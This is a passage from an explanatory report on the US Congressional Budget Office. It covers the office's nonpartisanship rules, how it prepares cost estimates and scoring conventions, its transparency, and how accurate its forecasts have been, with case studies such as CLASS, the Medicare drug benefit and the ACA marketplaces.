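One reply is that Congress asked for costs, and Joyce traces CBO's focus on them directly to its mandate. CBO has also estimated some benefits, including how many people would gain insurance under the health law and how the 2009 stimulus law would affect employment. But these estimates don't count under the budget rules, so members can easily ignore them.

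CBO's history suggests that more numbers alone wouldn't fix this. A 1981 law required the office to estimate what federal bills would cost state and local governments. Those governments hoped the publicity would discourage Congress from imposing costs on them. CBO produced between 470 and 675 of these estimates a year from 1983 to 1989. It found that Congress, with few exceptions, ignored them in debate, probably because they placed no binding limit on anything. Federal costs get attention because Congress has attached consequences to them, and it could do the same for other things.

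Joyce has proposed that CBO compare the cost and effectiveness of a wide range of policies. This would answer part of the complaint but make the rule harder to follow. An analyst who compares a drug benefit with a highway has to decide how much a longer life is worth relative to a shorter commute. CBO makes no recommendations because policy choices involve value judgments that it believes it shouldn't make.

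### Warnings about debt

CBO comes closest to breaking its rule when it writes about federal debt. The 2024 options volume opens with a projection that debt will reach 122 percent of the country's yearly economic output by the end of 2034. CBO lists the dangers, including slower growth and a higher risk of a fiscal crisis, and says lawmakers "would need to make significant policy changes" to put the budget on a sustainable path. All 76 options that follow would reduce the deficit.

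This statement is conditional, so it leaves Congress free to raise taxes, cut benefits, do some of both, or decide that it can live with the debt. But a volume of ways to reduce the deficit still treats the deficit as the problem to solve, and economists disagree about how dangerous the debt is. Rivlin alluded to this disagreement in her 2015 speech, long after she had left CBO and was free to give her own opinion, when she called the level of debt "nervous-making" whatever the economist Paul Krugman might say.

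Joyce suggested in 2015 that CBO might consider speaking up more about the fiscal imbalance, but warned that this could damage its nonpartisan credibility. He preferred extending its baseline beyond ten years so that the projections would draw attention to the problem. That would technically comply with the rule, although using a longer baseline is also a choice about what to measure.

The warnings have probably been safe because politicians in both parties say they dislike debt, and because CBO doesn't say whose taxes or benefits should change. When the two Budget chairmen backed Swagel in 2023, one raised debt and the other climate change. Each wanted CBO to pay more attention to an issue that worried his party, but neither asked it for recommendations.

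### Rules for staff and advisers

An office that avoids recommendations could still lose trust if its analysts campaigned in their free time. The law requires the director to hire staff without regard to political affiliation, but it gives them little protection once they are hired. As of 1990, CBO employees did not get tenure, and a director could easily dismiss them. When Rudolph Penner became director in 1983, some people advised him to fire the old staff, as if he were taking over a congressional office. He kept them to preserve CBO's nonpartisan image.

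For most jobs, CBO considers whether candidates can do the work objectively and whether others will see them as free from political bias. This is in slight tension with the ban on considering affiliation, since the obvious way to judge how others will see a candidate is to look at any record of party work. CBO can presumably reconcile the two by treating prominent Democratic and Republican activists the same way.

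CBO employees face strict limits on political activity and on financial interests that conflict with their work. Senior staff must also file financial disclosures with the clerk of the House. In 2012 this applied to anyone earning about $120,000 or more, and CBO's general counsel reviewed the forms for conflicts. The U.S. Code's *Executive exchange program* lets up to five people from private organizations work at CBO at a time. They may not see trade secrets or other nonpublic information that would be commercially valuable to their employers.

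CBO treats the outside experts on its advisory panels differently because it wants a mix of views. Its 1990 economic panel included the research director of the AFL-CIO, the main US labor federation, and the head of fiscal policy studies at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Since March 2015, CBO has required its advisers to disclose significant financial interests and "substantial" political activity when they join and every year afterward.

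CBO judges an adviser's political activity by whether it would visibly connect the agency with a campaign, politician or cause. The adviser's opinions are irrelevant. Working for a campaign or giving an officeholder sustained help with policy positions counts as such a connection, but endorsing a candidate or giving occasional advice does not. CBO can respond by warning the staff who deal with the adviser, keeping the adviser out of certain discussions, or removing the adviser from the panel.

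The public can ask to see the advisers' forms, but access is limited. According to Demand Progress, an advocacy group, readers normally have to view the forms at CBO's offices, on a computer with no internet connection, and can't download or print them.

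## How estimates are made and what is published about them

The rule against recommendations leads critics to argue about CBO's numbers, which they can only do well if they know where the numbers come from. CBO publishes a good deal about how it makes its estimates, but its analysts do much of their work in private, while a committee is still drafting a bill. Congress also makes several of the choices that affect a score most.

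### From a request to a published estimate

Congress set the order in which CBO answers requests in the U.S. Code, which puts the two Budget Committees first, then the committees that handle appropriations and taxes, then every other committee, and individual members last. A member can email CBO a draft bill and may get a rough figure by phone if an analyst has time. But Hadley, then CBO's deputy director, testified in *The Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* (2018) that the office generally couldn't produce formal estimates for anyone except the Budget Committees, the committees responsible for the subject and the party leaders.

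The majority party chairs the committees, so it has the most influence over which questions CBO studies, but a committee's senior minority member can also request a report.

Committees often consult CBO long before a bill is public. A committee considering three versions of a drug benefit might send all three to CBO, get preliminary figures back by email, and drop the two that cost too much. As long as the proposals stay private, CBO keeps the figures and the committee's name confidential. Once a proposal is public, such as when a member has introduced it as a bill, CBO gives its preliminary figures to anyone who asks.

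Members would probably ask for fewer early estimates if their opponents could see them. The drawback of confidentiality is that a committee can abandon an idea because of its estimated cost without the public learning about the idea or the estimate. Confidentiality depends on CBO's computer security. In November 2025, suspected foreign hackers broke into its systems and may have exposed its communications with congressional offices, according to the Data Foundation's *Statement on the Congressional Budget Office Security Incident* (2025), which drew on news reports.

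Once a full committee approves a bill, CBO must give Congress a formal estimate, which it always publishes. Hadley reported that CBO had produced formal estimates for more than 95 percent of such bills over the previous decade.

### The right to data

An analyst preparing an estimate usually needs data from the agency that would carry out the bill. Much of it is public, but some of the most useful data, such as tax records and the rebates that drug companies pay, is restricted. Reaching a formal agreement to use restricted data took from less than a month to five years, according to CBO's *The Congressional Budget Office's Access to Data From Federal Agencies* (2021). Layers of review could delay even informal requests, and did so more often when CBO was estimating the cost of a policy that the agency opposed.

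Agencies could also refuse CBO's requests by citing the 1974 Act's exception for material that is illegal to disclose. The House Budget Committee Democrats' *The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) Data Sharing Act* (2024) describes one such refusal, which affected a 2023 report on Medicaid's limits on paying for care in psychiatric institutions. CBO asked an agency for data identifying the institutions, and the agency refused, citing the exception and a health law from 2000. As a result, CBO couldn't examine spending at those institutions and had to rely partly on less detailed figures.

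Congress removed the exception in September 2024, after the House Budget Committee approved the change by 30 votes to 0 (House Budget Committee, *Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act*, 2024). Agencies must now give CBO any available material that its director considers necessary, even without a written agreement, as long as CBO protects it as strictly as the law requires the agency to. A later law can limit this right of access only by referring to it explicitly.

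The statute still sets no penalty for an agency that refuses or delays CBO's requests for data. A year after the change, CBO (2025) reported that it still had problems with agencies' responsiveness and with its legal authority to see particularly sensitive data.

### What the analyst does

The analyst compares the bill with the baseline, which is itself a forecast. CBO (2025) gives the example of a 2024 farm bill that would have limited increases in food benefits for low-income households. The benefits depend on the price of a standard basket of foods, and CBO expected official reviews in 2027 and 2032 to raise that price. If the reviews did not raise it, the limit would save less than CBO had estimated, even if CBO had understood the bill perfectly.

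CBO has detailed computer models for large, established programs, but an analyst estimating the cost of a new program may have little more than records of similar events and some arithmetic. The Railway Safety Act of 2023 would have created a fund to reimburse communities for responding to spills of hazardous materials. CBO used Transportation Department data to estimate that about 80 such spills would occur each year, at an average cost of about $230,000 each. That comes to about $18 million a year. Most spills would probably cost less than the average and the worst could cost several times more, so the total could vary a lot from year to year.

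Analysts also have to decide what a bill means. A 2019 bill would have clarified that the Indian Health Service was responsible for treating all Native Americans in certain jails and detention centers, wherever they came from. The service told CBO that it might have to provide significantly more care. CBO concluded that the bill would only clear up occasional confusion about prisoners from outside the local area, so it estimated no significant cost. An agency knows its own work well, but it may have reasons to overstate the money it needs, so CBO has to be free to disagree.

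JCT estimates the revenue effects of changes to income, payroll, excise, estate and gift taxes, while CBO estimates those of changes to tariffs. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2018) explains that CBO gives JCT detailed information about its economic and revenue projections, and JCT measures tax changes against them. For the 2022 law that subsidized clean energy, JCT estimated the cost of the tax credits and CBO estimated the cost of the grants.

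People at different levels of the office then review the draft. They check, among other things, that it is consistent with CBO's other projections.

CBO sends the finished estimate to the bill's sponsor, the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees, and the Budget Committees, and posts it online soon afterwards. An earlier CBO policy promised to get estimates to all interested parties simultaneously "insofar as possible." A committee chairman therefore can't keep an unfavorable formal estimate from the other party while he prepares a response, although he may already know the rough result from preliminary figures.

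Reports follow slightly different rules. The person who requested one gets a copy 24 hours before everyone else. If that person withdraws the request when the work is nearly finished, CBO publishes the report anyway. Without this rule, a chairman could cancel a study after learning that its findings were unwelcome.

### The rules that limit discretion

CBO's analysts can't choose a new framework for each bill they score. Most of the rules come from budget laws, yearly budget resolutions, House and Senate rules, and a 1967 report by a presidential commission. CBO worked out others with the Budget Committees and OMB.

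| Convention | Where it comes from | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure bills against current law, with exceptions | A 1985 deficit-control law | Congress, by passing a law |
| Count ten years of effects on taxes and on programs that don't need yearly funding | Budget laws and congressional rules | Congress, by changing those laws or rules |
| Give a single figure | CBO's practice, because budget rules need one | CBO in theory, but only Congress can remove the need |
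| Aim for the middle of the likely outcomes | CBO's practice | CBO |
| Leave out effects on the size of the economy unless told to include them | Congressional rules, budget resolutions and committee requests | Either chamber, or a Budget Committee for a particular bill |
| Use JCT's figures for most taxes | Statute | Congress, by passing a law |

The current-law rule has large exceptions. CBO must usually assume that a program will continue after it expires if it costs more than $50 million a year and began before August 1997. Extending food benefits, for example, appears to cost nothing because the baseline already includes the extension. For newer programs, CBO consults the Budget Committees on whether to assume they will continue. CBO must also assume that Social Security will pay full benefits even after its trust fund runs out.

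Estimates don't assume that an expiring income-tax cut will continue, as they do for spending programs under the rule, so extending the tax cut appears to cost the full amount. Supporters of tax cuts can fairly complain about this difference, which was part of the background to the 2025 dispute over the baseline. But the rule can also hurt supporters of spending programs, because a new program meant to last three years can be estimated at ten years of costs.

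CBO gives single figures, known as point estimates, because Congress needs them to enforce its budget rules. If a budget resolution lets a committee spend an extra $50 billion, budget officials can't determine whether a bill estimated to cost between $40 billion and $65 billion would break the limit. But a single figure also encourages people to ignore the uncertainty that CBO describes in the accompanying text.

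Ordinary estimates allow for changes in behavior, such as farmers planting different crops or more people claiming a benefit, but they assume the bill won't change the size of the economy. A dynamic score also includes the bill's effect on total output and the resulting changes in spending and revenue.

Proponents say dynamic scoring gives a more accurate picture of a bill's cost, according to Gravelle's Congressional Research Service report, *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process*. Hadley warned that dynamic scores are complicated and hard to finish when a bill is moving quickly. In 2018, Congress required a dynamic score, when feasible, for any bill with gross budget effects of at least 0.25 percent of the economy's yearly output, a threshold of about $50 billion at the time. A Budget Committee could also request one for a smaller bill.

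Dynamic scoring can make a tax cut look more expensive, though many people expect the opposite. Using its ordinary method, CBO estimated in June 2025 that the House version of President Trump's tax bill would add $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. With economic effects included, the figure rose to $2.8 trillion. CBO expected some extra growth, but it also expected the bill to raise interest rates and make the existing debt more expensive.

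### The $15 minimum wage

CBO's work on the minimum wage shows how much can depend on a disputed assumption. The federal minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. In July 2019, CBO estimated the effects of raising it to $15 by 2025, and in February 2021 it did the same for a new bill with a similar goal.

CBO first projected how many people would earn less than $15 an hour in 2025 if the law stayed the same. It then used published research to estimate how many jobs employers would cut as the minimum wage rose to $15. Both steps were uncertain, because fewer people would be affected if wages grew quickly without the increase, and because economists disagreed about how strongly employers respond to a higher minimum.

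| | 2019 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate of jobs lost | 1.3 million | 1.4 million |
| Range with about a two-thirds chance of including the true figure | About zero to 3.7 million | About zero to 2.7 million |
| People lifted out of poverty | 1.3 million | 0.9 million |

The 2019 report also estimated that 17 million workers who would otherwise earn less than $15 an hour would get a raise. The central figures for job losses aren't perfectly comparable, because the first is a median and the second is an average.

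Opponents of the increase cited the job losses, sometimes using the 3.7 million figure as if it were the forecast. Supporters cited the raises and the reduction in poverty, and some also attacked the estimate. Arindrajit Dube, an economist whose research has found little or no job loss from past increases, argued that CBO had assumed a much stronger response from employers than the best evidence supported. David Neumark, another leading researcher on the subject, has argued that most American studies find job losses. The low end of CBO's range was close to Dube's view, so the range covered much of this disagreement.

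CBO had explained its method and released an interactive tool on the minimum wage, which it lists among its publications with computer code. Critics could therefore dispute CBO's assumption about how employers respond to higher wages instead of guessing at its motives, although publication didn't settle the argument.

The 2021 report also estimated that the bill would increase deficits by $54 billion over ten years. It gave a single figure, as budget rules require. No budget rule depends on the number of jobs lost, so CBO could emphasize the range for that estimate.

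### What CBO publishes and what it withholds

CBO reports to Congress every year on its efforts to be transparent. In the latest report, from April 2026, it describes several kinds of material it publishes (CBO 2026).

- Many cost estimates have a section on the basis for the figures, and some have another on uncertainty. They also explain differences from earlier estimates of similar provisions.
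- Working papers explain methods in more detail. One from February 2026, *Key Methods That CBO Used to Estimate the Macroeconomic Effects* (2026), covers the economic analysis of the 2025 tax law.
- CBO released 51 data files in 2025, including the figures behind its main budget projections.
- CBO has 25 collections of files on GitHub, a website for sharing computer code. They include code for ten models that it released within eight days in February 2026. One estimates revenue from tariffs, and another projects the Social Security trust funds.
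- CBO published answers to 37 written questions that members sent after hearings in 2025.

CBO also publishes reviews of its past errors.

CBO withholds its work on proposals that aren't yet public, along with data that the law protects. The U.S. Code requires the director to let the public copy information CBO gets from agencies, except for national security secrets, some commercial information and private personal data. A committee can also tell CBO not to release information it obtained at the committee's request.

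*Scoring the Score Keepers*, a critical report by OpenTheBooks, a group that tracks government spending, notes that CBO is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act because that law covers only the executive branch. The report also criticizes CBO for not releasing staff names. That criticism is at least partly wrong, since published estimates can name the people responsible. CBO's short estimate for the 2024 data law, which the House Budget Committee reprinted, named Matthew Pickford as the contact and H. Samuel Papenfuss as the reviewer.

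### The demand for every model

In 2017, after CBO's estimates angered Republicans trying to replace President Obama's health law, Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced the CBO Show Your Work Act. It would have required CBO to publish its models and data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its results. The case for it was reasonable, because a CBO estimate can determine whether a bill passes, and independent researchers might find mistakes that CBO's reviewers had missed.

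In early 2018, Alice Rivlin testified at the last of a series of House Budget Committee hearings on CBO. She agreed that CBO should be as transparent as possible, but said that critics seemed to imagine a vast store of models that could estimate the cost of any policy. Congress often considers policies that nobody has tried, so no model exists, and analysts have to reason from patchy data about vaguely similar programs. Rivlin told the committee that "more transparency requires more staff," because writing up each new method so that others could reproduce it would take time away from the next estimate.

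Rivlin's argument is convincing for one-off estimates like the one for hazardous spills. CBO can explain in a paragraph that it expected 80 spills a year, and building a model would add little. The argument is less convincing for models that CBO uses repeatedly, because CBO has to write the code anyway and outside checks could improve many later estimates. Even if CBO published these models, outsiders couldn't run some of them properly without tax records or other data that CBO isn't allowed to share.

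In 2026, *A Good Start*, a commentary on CBO's return to GitHub, welcomed the new code but argued that readers could see only parts of the process and still couldn't follow an estimate through to the final score. It also called JCT a "black box." CBO can't fix that by publishing more about its own work.

### Writing bills to fit the rules

Lawmakers and lobbyists can take advantage of CBO's rules without seeing its code. One example is CLASS, a long-term-care program that was part of Obama's 2010 health law. Workers could choose to pay monthly premiums and would receive at least $50 a day if they came to need help with basic tasks such as bathing and dressing. But they had to pay for five years before they could claim anything.

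Suppose a program like this collects $10 billion a year in premiums from the first year and pays out $15 billion a year in benefits from the sixth. In its first ten years it collects $100 billion and pays out $75 billion, so it appears to save $25 billion. In the next ten years it loses $50 billion, which a ten-year score would leave out.

CBO estimated that CLASS would save $72 billion over ten years, more than half of the $132 billion it expected the whole health law to save. Saldin (2014), in *Gaming the Congressional Budget Office*, argues that the program's designers chose the five-year wait to get a good score. A waiting period also discourages people from signing up only when they already need care, but private insurers' waiting periods rarely exceeded 100 days, which makes Saldin's explanation more plausible.

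CBO followed the rules, but it also warned that CLASS would add to deficits "in a large and growing fashion" a few years after the ten-year window closed. The warning got much less attention than the $72 billion figure.

Senator Judd Gregg, a New Hampshire Republican, and several colleagues got Congress to bar the CLASS program from starting unless it was projected to be financially sound for 75 years. About 19 months after Obama signed the law, his administration said it couldn't find a way to make CLASS work. Congress repealed the program in early 2013. The projected savings had already helped the health law pass.

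According to Saldin, Republicans have also designed bills around CBO's scoring rules, including two of the main domestic laws of George W. Bush's presidency. A simple way to do this is to give a tax cut an early expiry date. A cut that costs $100 billion a year has a score of $1 trillion if it lasts ten years but only $500 billion if it lasts five, even if its sponsors expect a later Congress to extend it.

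The ten-year window can also hurt policies that weren't designed to exploit it, if their savings come late. Curing a patient of hepatitis C costs the government money now and may save money on that patient's care for decades, but an ordinary score leaves out any savings after the tenth year. In answers to members' questions, CBO (2026) said it could estimate the longer-term effects of such treatments on request, where practicable. It would express the later costs and savings as a present value, which is what they are worth today. CBO also adds information about later decades to some cost estimates, so that the Budget Committees can enforce rules against bills that would increase deficits in the long run.

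## How accurate the estimates are and how errors are handled

Every year, CBO compares its budget projections with what actually happened and publishes the results, even when they reflect badly on the agency. Congress fights about the cost estimates for individual laws, but CBO checks those much less often, mostly because there is often no outcome to compare them with.

### Two measures of error

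A forecast error is the forecast minus the actual result. Suppose a forecaster has made *n* forecasts, with errors e₁, …, eₙ.

Mean error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) ÷ n

Root-mean-square error = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) ÷ n]

The mean error measures whether estimates tend to be too high or too low. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so a forecaster who makes large errors in both directions can still have a mean error of zero. The root-mean-square error measures the typical size of an error, and gives large errors extra weight because it squares them. CBO also uses the average absolute error, which averages the sizes of the errors regardless of direction.

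The errors below are from CBO's deficit projections for the four most recent fiscal years for which it has published reviews. They are percentages of gross domestic product (GDP), the country's yearly economic output. A plus sign means that CBO expected a larger deficit than the government ran.

| Fiscal year | Error | Error squared |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | +0.8 | 0.64 |
| 2023 | −3.9 | 15.21 |
| 2024 | −1.1 | 1.21 |
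| 2025 | +0.7 | 0.49 |
| Total | −3.5 | 17.55 |

The mean error is −3.5 ÷ 4, or about −0.9, so CBO underestimated deficits on average. The root-mean-square error is the square root of 17.55 ÷ 4, or about 2.1. Nearly all of the error comes from 2023, when CBO overestimated revenue by $477 billion and underestimated spending by $564 billion. Without that year, the mean error is about +0.1 and the root-mean-square error is about 0.9. Four forecasts are far too few to show a bias.

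Errors in revenue and spending projections can also offset each other, which hides them in the deficit projection. CBO's *Accuracy of Projections* reports that the agency underestimated 2022 revenue by 10 percent and spending by 5 percent, and the two errors mostly cancelled. The errors for 2024 didn't cancel, since CBO underestimated revenue by only 1 percent but spending by 6 percent (CBO 2025).

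### Forecasts of the economy

Budget projections depend on economic forecasts, because faster growth brings in more tax and higher interest rates make the debt more expensive. CBO (2023) compared CBO's forecasting record since 1976 with the administration's and with that of the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. (CBO published a newer assessment in 2025.) The table shows errors in five-year forecasts, in percentage points. The growth and unemployment forecasts date from 1979 to 2018, and the inflation and interest rate forecasts from 1983 to 2018.

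| Forecast | Measure | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth after inflation | Mean error | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| | Root-mean-square error | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment rate | Mean error | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| | Root-mean-square error | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Consumer price inflation | Mean error | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| | Root-mean-square error | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Interest rate on 3-month Treasury bills | Mean error | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
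| | Root-mean-square error | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

CBO's forecasts were about as accurate as the private forecasters' and slightly more accurate than the administration's. The administration's growth forecasts were too high by half a percentage point a year on average. After five years, an error of that size makes the forecast economy about 2.5 percent larger than the real one, and makes projected tax revenue too high as well. The comparison with the administration is a little unfair, because administrations assume that Congress will adopt the president's policies and CBO doesn't.

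The administration forecast interest rates more accurately, though everyone expected them to be higher than they were. Low rates make a president's budget look better, so the administration's forecasts may have been more accurate by luck, because they were optimistic.

A recent White House growth forecast fits the pattern. President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers projected growth of roughly 4 percent a year from 2025 through 2028. The *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* puts actual growth at about 2.5 percent in fiscal 2025 and 2.2 percent in fiscal 2026. The tracker is published by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits.

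CBO also uses its past errors to show how uncertain its current forecasts are. In early 2023 it expected growth to average 1.9 percent over five years. Its root-mean-square error for such forecasts was 1.2 percentage points, so it estimated a two-thirds chance that growth would average between 0.6 and 3.1 percent.

### Projections of the budget

The newest review of budget projections, from January 2026, looked at projections for the budget year, which usually begins several months after CBO makes the projections (CBO, 2026).

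| Projection | Budget years | Average absolute error | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1983–2024 | 6 percent | Too high about as often as too low |
| Spending | 1993–2024 | 3 percent | Too high about three-quarters of the time |
| Deficit | 1985–2024 | 1.1 percent of GDP | Too high about two-thirds of the time |

Some taxes are much harder to predict than others. The average error for corporate income taxes was 18 percent, compared with 3 percent for payroll taxes.

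CBO also publishes longer evaluations of its projections for each part of the budget. The latest on spending, CBO (2023), covers projections from 1984 to 2021, and the latest on revenue dates from 2020. The latest on deficits and debt, from December 2024, covers projections made from 1984 to 2023. In it, CBO found that its deficit projections tended to be too high and its near-term errors were similar to the administration's.

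CBO's errors are larger the further ahead it projects. On average, it overestimated revenue by 1.2 percent for the budget year and by 5.6 percent for the sixth year of a projection. The December 2024 evaluation found that longer-term debt projections were also less accurate than shorter-term ones. A ten-year score depends on the later years as much as the early ones, so CBO's good short-term record is weaker evidence that its scores are accurate than it might seem.

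In June 2024, CBO expected customs duties to bring in $76 billion in fiscal 2025. They brought in $195 billion, because the Trump administration raised tariffs from February 2025 and CBO doesn't try to predict such decisions. In its review for 2025, CBO still counted the whole difference as an error, as it usually does, and found that it had overestimated the deficit by $214 billion. It showed that leaving out customs duties would reduce the overestimate to $95 billion, so readers can decide which figure is fairer. CBO also publishes data and code that outsiders can use to repeat its accuracy calculations.

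### Why single laws are harder to check

Most bills never become law, so their estimates can't be checked against actual spending. When a bill does pass, the Treasury records what the government spent, but nobody can observe what it would have spent without the law. Suppose the job-training program from the first section, which CBO expected to cost $10 billion a year, costs $12 billion. CBO may have underestimated how many people wanted training, or a recession may have put more people out of work, in which case the estimate might have been quite good.

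CBO's yearly reviews catch some of these errors. Before comparing a projection with the outcome, CBO adds its own cost estimates for laws passed since the projection. Any error in those estimates becomes part of the total error, mixed with errors from other sources.

Occasionally part of a law has its own entry in the budget. The 2025 tax law allowed changes to student loans, and the administration recorded $23 billion less in savings from them than CBO had projected. Even this comparison is only a partial check, because the recorded savings are themselves an estimate of what borrowers will repay.

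In 2022, Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) extra money to pursue unpaid taxes, and CBO expected this to raise $7.1 billion by the end of fiscal 2024. After a hearing in November 2025, Representative Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican, wrote that the IRS had collected only $1.3 billion, or 18 percent of the estimate.

CBO answered that the $1.3 billion came from particular efforts, such as pursuing rich people who hadn't filed returns, and that the IRS had never tracked everything it collected with the new money. CBO had already lowered its projections in February 2024, partly because the IRS was slow to hire and train auditors. The original estimate was probably too high, but there may be no data to show by how much.

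Cost estimates also lack the ranges that CBO gives for its main economic forecasts. CBO says calculating ranges would substantially delay its work for committees, and that it usually has better data on average outcomes than on the full range of possible outcomes. Without a range, readers can't tell whether CBO was overconfident, even when the result can be measured.

### The surplus that disappeared

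In January 2001, CBO projected budget surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion from 2002 through 2011. The government instead ran deficits totaling about $6.1 trillion, a difference of $11.7 trillion.

In a 2012 review of the decade, CBO attributed roughly 70 percent of the swing to new laws rather than forecasting errors. Its baseline assumes that Congress won't change the law, but Congress cut taxes in 2001 and 2003, paid for two wars, created a Medicare drug benefit and passed a large stimulus law.

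That still leaves more than $3 trillion. CBO didn't foresee the 2001 recession or the 2008 financial crisis, and it expected too much of the tax revenue from the stock market boom to continue. OMB projected about the same surplus in 2001, so having a second budget office didn't protect Congress from this mistake.

CBO's 2001 report included a chapter on uncertainty. By January 2002, CBO had reduced its projected surplus for the same ten years to $1.6 trillion. That was a quick correction for a forecasting office, but Congress had already passed a $1.35 trillion tax cut, which supporters had defended partly by pointing to the earlier projection.

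### The Medicare drug benefit

Medicare, the federal health program for older and some disabled people, began covering most prescription drugs in 2006. CBO estimated in 2003 that the law creating the benefit would cost $395 billion over ten years. The drug benefit itself cost roughly a third less than CBO had projected. Fewer people enrolled than CBO expected, and drug spending slowed across the country as popular medicines lost their patents and patients switched to cheaper generics. Competition between the private plans that provide the benefit may also have lowered costs, though its effect is hard to separate from the other causes.

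CBO lowered its projections as the data came in, and later published studies of generic drugs and of competition between the plans. In 2012 it reviewed new research and concluded that when Medicare patients fill more prescriptions, they need slightly less of other medical care. From then on it counted those savings when estimating the cost of bills that would change drug use.

The administration's own estimate was further off than CBO's. Medicare's chief actuary, Richard Foster, expected the law to cost more than $500 billion. Foster said that his boss, Thomas Scully, had threatened to fire him if he gave his estimates to Congress before the vote. Congress should still have had Foster's estimate, because nobody knew in 2003 which figure was more accurate, and an official who suppresses unwelcome estimates will suppress accurate ones too.

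### Enrollment in the health insurance marketplaces

President Obama's 2010 health law created marketplaces where people could buy subsidized private insurance. CBO expected about 21 million people to have marketplace coverage in 2016 and 24 million in 2019. The actual number was around 10 million in both years.

CBO had expected more employers to stop offering insurance, which would have sent their workers to the marketplaces. It had also expected the law's penalty for going without insurance to lead more people to buy it.

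CBO made the opposite mistake on Medicaid. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which campaigns for lower taxes, points out in *New Legislation Seeks Greater Accountability for CBO’s Estimates* that CBO projected 16 million new enrollees by 2019, assuming every state would expand the program. Enrollment reached 15 million even though only about three-fifths of states took part.

In a 2015 study for the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, Sherry Glied and two colleagues compared CBO's forecasts of the Affordable Care Act's effects with early results and with other forecasts. CBO had overestimated marketplace enrollment by 30 percent and underestimated Medicaid enrollment by about 14 percent, but it still came closer than many other prominent forecasters. The comparison with other forecasters is useful because nobody had tried anything like the law nationally, so any forecast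 was likely to have a large error.

In 2017, CBO reviewed its record of estimating the Affordable Care Act's subsidies. The next year it reduced its estimate of how much the penalty for being uninsured affected coverage by about a third, and in 2019 it introduced a new model of how people choose insurance. These were improvements, but they came after the old assumption about the penalty had affected CBO's estimates of the 2017 Republican health bills.

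Marketplace sign-ups reached about 24 million in 2025, after Congress made the subsidies much more generous in 2021. Because of that change, the 2025 total doesn't show that the 2010 projection was right.

### Does CBO underestimate savings?

The drug benefit was one of three examples in a 2010 paper by the health researcher Jon Gabel, also for the Commonwealth Fund. The others were a 1983 law that set a fixed hospital payment for each type of case and a 1997 law that cut several Medicare payments. Gabel found that CBO had underestimated the savings each time. For the 1997 law, actual savings were 50 percent higher than CBO had forecast for 1998 and more than double the forecast for 1999.

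At the time, Congress was about to vote on Obama's health law, and supporters thought CBO was giving too little credit to the law's cost controls. Gabel's three cases suggest that CBO can be too cautious when a law changes how doctors, hospitals or insurers behave. But three cases can't establish a general rule, and CBO was too optimistic about one of the health law's cost controls. The law created a center to test cheaper ways of paying for care, which CBO expected to save $2.8 billion in its first decade. In 2023, CBO estimated that the center had instead increased spending by $5.4 billion.

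### Often wrong or slanted

CBO's estimates are often wrong, and the best evidence is its own reviews of them. Whether the estimates are slanted depends on the direction of the errors and whom they help.

Critics sometimes confuse the size of CBO's errors with their direction. CBO has overestimated revenue about as often as it has underestimated it, but an opinion piece in RealClearMarkets (2026) argued that CBO has repeatedly underestimated revenue, and that this encourages tax increases and discourages tax cuts. The piece cited CBO's average revenue error of 6 percent, which ignores direction. It also cited CBO's 25 percent underestimate of corporate tax receipts in 2022, which was a large error, but in a single year and for the tax that CBO finds hardest to predict.

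CBO has usually overestimated spending and deficits, partly because it, like private forecasters, repeatedly expected interest rates to be higher than they turned out to be. These overestimates could make Congress more cautious about borrowing than it needs to be, but they don't obviously favor either party.

If CBO's estimates had a partisan slant, the errors would depend on which party's bill it was scoring. Its largest errors don't follow that pattern. CBO overestimated the cost of a Republican drug benefit and underestimated the cost of a Democratic expansion of Medicaid, but it also overestimated how many people would claim subsidies in the Democrats' marketplaces. There are too few laws of this size for a reliable statistical test. A mean error near zero wouldn't rule out bias either, since errors that always favored the party in power could cancel out if the parties alternated.

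Academic studies have mostly tested economic and budget forecasts, for which there is more data. In 1987, Mark Kamlet, David Mowery and Tsai-Tsu Su found that the executive branch's longer-range economic forecasts were more optimistic than CBO's. In 2005, George Krause and James Douglas compared projections from CBO and other federal agencies, and found little sign that an agency's institutional design affected the quality of its projections. They thought agencies' concern for their professional reputations mattered more. If they are right, insulating an office from politicians may improve its accuracy less than people hope, although it could still help the office publish its findings.

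Economists generally trust CBO. In 2017, the University of Chicago's IGM Forum asked its panel of prominent academic economists whether CBO had issued credible forecasts for both parties' proposals, allowing for the legal limits on its assumptions. Nearly all who had an opinion said it had. These economists have much the same training as CBO's analysts and may share their blind spots, but they would probably notice crude political bias.

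OpenTheBooks, the group that criticized CBO's secrecy, concedes that CBO's routine forecasts have been generally reliable and objects mainly to its estimates for landmark laws. That distinction is fair, and even an honest office would probably estimate landmark laws less accurately, because they have the fewest precedents.

### A law to require later checks

Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the *CBO Scoring Accountability Act* (2025) in April 2025. It would require CBO to review every major law each year for its first ten years and compare the results with earlier estimates. A law would count as major if CBO projected that it would change mandatory spending or revenue by at least 0.25 percent of GDP in a year, now roughly $80 billion. CBO would have to explain to Congress any difference of 10 percent or more for any provision of the law.

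NTUF supports the bill. Its strongest example is the 2022 tax credits for electric vehicles, which the original estimate put at about $14 billion over ten years. Later estimates ranged from around $200 billion to around $400 billion. NTUF links some of the increase to a Treasury Department rule on leased vehicles. A yearly review would have alerted Congress to the increase and could have separated the effects of the rule from mistakes in the estimate. However, JCT estimated the tax credits, and the bill would require CBO to provide the explanation.

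The 10 percent trigger looks too sensitive. CBO's average error for all corporate tax receipts is 18 percent, and single provisions are usually harder to predict than a whole tax. A large law can have hundreds of provisions, so CBO could spend a lot of time explaining differences of a few million dollars, and the bill provides no extra money for that work.

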